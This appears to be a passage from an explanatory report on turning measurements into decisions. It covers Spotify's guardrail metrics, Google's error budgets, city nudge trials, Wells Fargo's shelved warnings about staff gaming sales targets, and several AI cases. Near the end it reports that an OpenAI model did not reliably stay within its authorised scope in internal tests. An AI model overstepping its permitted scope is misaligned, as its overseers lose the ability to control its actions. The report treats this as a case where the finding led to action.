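A *guardrail metric* is a second measure that must not worsen by more than a stated margin if a change is to go ahead. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music-streaming company Spotify uses guardrail metrics in A/B tests, which compare a random group of users given a new version of a product with users of the old one. In one example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail because people might only switch from podcasts to music.

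The obvious way to use a guardrail is to check whether podcast minutes fell significantly and go ahead if they didn't. This rewards small experiments, because with little data hardly any fall is statistically significant. A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The team has to show that any fall is smaller than the margin, so a lack of data counts against the change. Here are four invented experiments with a margin of 1 per cent:

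| Experiment | Estimated change in podcast minutes | 90 per cent interval | Significant fall? | Fall shown to be under 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2% | −0.8% to +0.4% | No | Yes |
| B | 0.0% | −1.5% to +1.5% | No | No |
| C | −0.5% | −0.8% to −0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| D | −1.4% | −2.0% to −0.8% | Yes | No |

Experiment B has a better estimate than A but fails the non-inferiority test, because the true effect could still be a fall of 1.5 per cent. Under this test, a manager who cut the sample to hide a fall would only make the change harder to approve, although the same trick worked in the simulated audits described earlier.

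Spotify's full rule recommends releasing a change only if all of these hold:

1. At least one success metric has significantly improved.
2. Every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test.
3. No metric has got significantly worse.
4. No test of the experiment's own quality has failed, such as a check that the two groups are the planned sizes.

The third condition makes the rule stricter than the margins alone would. Experiment C passes its guardrail but fails this condition because its fall, though small, is statistically significant. With enough users, almost any real fall would become significant and block the change. The margin therefore sets how much uncertainty Spotify accepts, and teams can't use it to justify a known harm.

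Adding guardrails makes it harder for good changes to pass. Suppose a change does no harm and each of ten independent guardrail tests has an 80 per cent chance of showing this. The chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or just under 11 per cent. Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by giving each test more power. To keep the overall probability of rejecting a good change to at most β, they limit each test's false negative rate to β/(G + 1), where G is the number of guardrails and the extra 1 is for the success metrics. With β at 20 per cent and ten guardrails, each test needs 98.2 per cent power, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as 80 per cent. The third and fourth conditions raise the requirement slightly, because they add ways to wrongly reject a good change.

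The significance level of the guardrail tests doesn't need correcting for the number of tests. The 12 probes described earlier did, because any single flag counted. A harmful change has to pass every guardrail, so adding guardrails can't make it easier to approve. Success metrics do need the correction, because an improvement in any one of them is enough, and a team could otherwise list twenty and wait for one to improve by chance.

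### How Spotify uses the results

Every experiment at Spotify must include company-wide guardrails, such as the app's stability, and others specific to the feature being tested (Rydberg, 2026, *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*). Rydberg also recommends defining the guardrails before the experiment starts.

His headline figure of 42 per cent is hard to interpret because he first describes it as experiments rolled back after a guardrail detected a decline, but later includes changes that simply failed to improve their target. The article also appears on the website where Spotify sells its experimentation software. According to the article, a failed guardrail doesn't automatically cancel a change. The team is supposed to investigate how large and lasting the decline is and whether the metric matters to users, so someone still has to judge whether to follow the rule's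 recommendation.

Spotify also measures whether its experiments can inform a decision. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* counts an experiment as "learning" if it ran correctly and found an improvement, found a decline, or had enough data to make a neutral result informative. In the two parts of the company that run about 80 per cent of its experiments, about 64 per cent of experiments met this standard, while only about 12 per cent found an improvement worth releasing. A manager who judged teams by their share of winning experiments would therefore ignore most of the useful results and give teams a reason not to look for declines.

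Teams could game the learning rate too, for example by planning to detect only large effects so that a small experiment counts as having enough data. Spotify warns of this and suggests tracking the precision of the estimates, the number of completed experiments and the share of wins alongside the learning rate.

Guardrails on separate experiments can also miss a slow decline. If fifty changes each lower a metric by 0.2 per cent, too little for most experiments to detect, together they lower it by almost 10 per cent. A long-running comparison group that receives none of the changes would reveal the total decline.

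### Google's error budgets

A guardrail applies to one change at a time, while an *error budget* limits the total harm over a period, whichever change caused it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is Google's published example of such a policy, written for an invented online game. The game's target is to answer 99.9 per cent of requests successfully, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors.

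When errors over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Suppose the game normally has 50 errors a week, or 200 in four weeks, and an outage adds 900. The total of 1,100 would exceed the budget until the outage drops out of the four-week window, so the team would release no new features for almost a month.

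The policy also requires action before the budget runs out. If a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget, here more than 200 errors, the policy requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. In a worked scenario from Google Cloud, after a severe outage with no known cause, engineers first investigate with the developers, then pause feature releases if they still haven't found the cause after a week.

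Halting releases makes sense because changes cause most outages, roughly 70 per cent according to Thurgood. The halt also gives developers a reason to care about reliability, since unreliable releases use up the error budget they need for later ones. In the multitask model described earlier, a bonus for one task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. An error budget makes success at the rewarded task, releasing features, depend on reliability.

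People could still game the budget by changing what counts as an error, so the policy includes rules for misclassified errors. If someone wrongly left errors out of the budget, and counting them would have put the service below its target, the team must work on reliability. If someone wrongly counted errors against the budget and no users suffered, developers may keep building new features. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or what the policy requires. According to the document, the policy isn't meant as a punishment, which is sensible because people who expect to be punished for errors have more reason to hide them.

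The repair service could adopt a similar budget for bad repairs, measured by a rolling audit. Google's version is easier to run because a computer can count failed requests within seconds, whereas an audit takes weeks. But Google's budget covers only the failures that the count detects. A game that quickly returned the wrong score would stay within its budget if the system counted every response as a success. The published policy is a template, so it isn't evidence of how often Google's teams halt releases.

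### Which tested ideas cities adopted

Spotify and Google connect measurements to decisions they make routinely, but many organisations run a one-off test and then have to decide what to do with the result. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) measured how often such results lead to action. They followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which designs "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour. In one trial, a city sent people with unpaid traffic fines either its usual letter or a simpler one, and compared how many paid within three months.

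The researchers contacted every department from 2021 onwards and found that cities had gone on to use the tested nudge after only 27 per cent of the trials. Adoption should have been easy, because the nudges were cheap, the cities had helped to design them, and the evidence came from their own residents.

| Feature of the trial | Share of trials whose nudge the city adopted |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
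| Estimated effect was positive but not significant | 25% |
| Estimated effect was positive and significant | 30% |
| City contact had left | 19% |
| City contact still worked there | 33% |
| Trial created a new communication | 12% |
| Trial changed an existing communication | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to adoption. The adoption rate rose from 17 per cent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent in the third with the largest, but chance could explain this. The largest difference was between existing and new communications, a gap of 55 percentage points where researchers and nudge specialists had expected 11. If the city already sent a letter every year, someone only had to change the wording. If the letter had been created for the trial, someone had to find the staff, money and time to send it again, and usually the city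 sent nothing.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. The gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage can't explain it. It also appeared within the same city, so differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either. But the researchers didn't assign trials at random to new or existing communications, so some other difference between the two kinds may have contributed. With only 73 trials, they could also have missed a moderate effect of the evidence.

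They then asked city employees what would have helped. Staff in both groups surveyed rated leaders making adoption a priority as more helpful than funding or training, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. The researchers estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement that adopting every effective nudge would have produced.

The trials tested whether to start something, whereas a Goodhart probe more often tests whether to stop something already under way. If inertia is as strong as this study suggests, it will usually keep the suspect change in place. An evaluator can reverse this effect by making the change temporary. If the new repair process ends on 1 October unless the audit clears it, somebody has to act to keep it, and it will lapse if everyone forgets the audit. Adding the audit result to the agenda of a meeting that already decides on extensions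 would also help, much as changing an existing letter did.

### The warnings that Wells Fargo shelved

Wells Fargo, an American bank, had good evidence that staff were gaming its sales targets twelve years before it abolished them. Its retail branches gave staff demanding targets for the number of products they sold, such as current accounts and credit cards. To meet them, some employees opened accounts that customers didn't want or hadn't authorised. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by its independent directors and an outside law firm, describes what happened to the early warnings.

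In August 2004, a manager in Wells Fargo's investigations department wrote a report on "gaming". Cases of staff manipulating or misrepresenting sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they fell short. Two other banks had changed their incentives and then dismissed far fewer people for such offences. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing its sales goals, and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

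The report reached the then chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer, personnel staff and the head of sales development, and people discussed it at a meeting that October. The directors found no evidence that the report went any higher. In December, a task force sent a memo about its own work to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, but left out the August report's findings. The bank abolished the goals in September 2016, after regulators announced penalties and the public learned that it had dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales practices in a little over five years.

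Wells Fargo also tracked a reasonable measure of quality, the share of new accounts that received more than a token deposit. It fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. Regional managers complained repeatedly that the goals produced worthless accounts, but senior managers treated such accounts as a normal by-product of selling and feared that stricter rules would reduce good sales too. The bad accounts made the problem worse, because the bank set each year's goal above the previous year's inflated total.

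From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if this share fell below 85 per cent. That made the share a target as well, and some employees moved their own money, or money from a customer's other account, into new accounts to make them look used. The share recovered to more than 95 per cent by 2016. The directors link the recovery to the bank's increasing attention to sales practices, and allegations of misconduct also fell. But by the end of 2013 the bank had tied branch staff's pay to the same measure, so some of the recovery may have come from gaming.

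In 2011 and 2013 the bank's auditors rated the systems for catching misconduct "Effective", partly because the bank investigated violations and fired the people responsible. In 2012 they concluded that the pay plans were adequately balanced, mainly from reading the plans, and didn't interview the staff paid under them. The auditors were checking that a process existed while the number of people it caught kept growing.

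Senior managers also disagreed with their critics about what counted as bad news. Figures in 2013 showed that the bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of branch staff a year for sales violations. As the directors point out, this counted only those who were caught, but the chief executive and Tolstedt took it as proof that almost everyone was honest. That interpretation would have been harder to sustain if the bank had agreed on a limit in 2004 and required someone to act on it.

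The directors had reasons to present themselves well. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls their investigation only nominally independent and notes that the report appeared two weeks before a vote on their re-election. An adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who led the investigation. This is more a reason to be cautious about how they divide the blame between managers and the board than about the dates and contents of the early memos.

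Regulators eventually penalised people whose job was to pass warnings on. Banking Dive reported in January 2025 that David Julian, a former chief auditor, was fined $7 million, partly for failing to escalate the misconduct adequately. He appealed, and three months later the OCC, the federal bank regulator, settled for $100,000 (OCC, 2025). Such a small penalty, so long after the events, probably does little to make an auditor speak up.

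### Findings that led to action

Google used long-running experiments to decide how many ads to show. More ads bring in more money at first, but people who see too many poor ones learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured this effect by showing two randomly chosen groups of users different ads for a long period, then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from what they had learned. The researchers used such results to predict long-term effects from short experiments, and Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

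This finding had an advantage over the Wells Fargo memo because it expressed the harm in clicks and future revenue, which the decision-makers already wanted to protect. They could cut the advertisements without choosing between users and profit. An evaluator can't count on avoiding that choice, but can often translate a loss of quality into refunds, repeat calls or lost customers.

Sometimes the best response is to drop the metric. In 2026, Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of AI usage. People can climb such a ranking by giving an AI tool pointless work, and more usage doesn't show that anyone achieved more. Adding guardrails to a measure like this wouldn't be worth the trouble, because nobody needs the number.

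OpenAI withdrew its support in 2026 for two tests of AI coding ability after audits found faults in them. One was SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems used in several studies described earlier. Auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The fault rate for the whole set is probably lower because the auditors chose problems that looked suspicious, but at least about 16 per cent of the 500 are faulty. Withdrawing a score is a modest decision, like METR's refusal to call any of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, but it stops other people from relying on a bad number.

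OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September 2026, when it shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The results arrived while the release could still be stopped, and they reached people with the power to stop it. Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI had set a limit in advance or decided after seeing the results.

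These cases don't show how often findings lead to action, because companies seldom publicise the findings they ignore. The 73 city trials are better evidence of this, since DellaVigna and colleagues followed up every trial the unit had run in that period.

### When the people who made the rule can change it

An organization may drop even a clear rule before the rule requires a hard decision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

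Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, it loses influence and less careful developers set the pace. Competition raises the cost threshold by making an unnecessary pause more expensive (C1) and reducing the harm that a necessary one prevents (C2), because a rival may cause the same harm anyway. If C1 doubled from £40,000 to £80,000 and C2 halved from £200,000 to £100,000, the threshold would rise from 17 to 44 per cent.

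Critics replied that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition. Anthropic could foresee rivals when it made the pledge, and a pledge to pause that lapses when a rival is close will probably lapse when it is most needed. Critics also worried that without fixed limits, danger could increase gradually and never reach a point that forced a decision. Both sides could be right. A pause by one company may achieve little, and outsiders who relied on the pledge still lost a protection they thought they had.

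The repair firm can reduce this problem by requiring board approval for any change to its rule and applying changes only to probes that haven't started. Google's policy similarly sends disagreements to an executive above the team that wants to release. A company that makes a promise about its own conduct has no authority above it unless a law, contract or regulator can hold it to the original terms.
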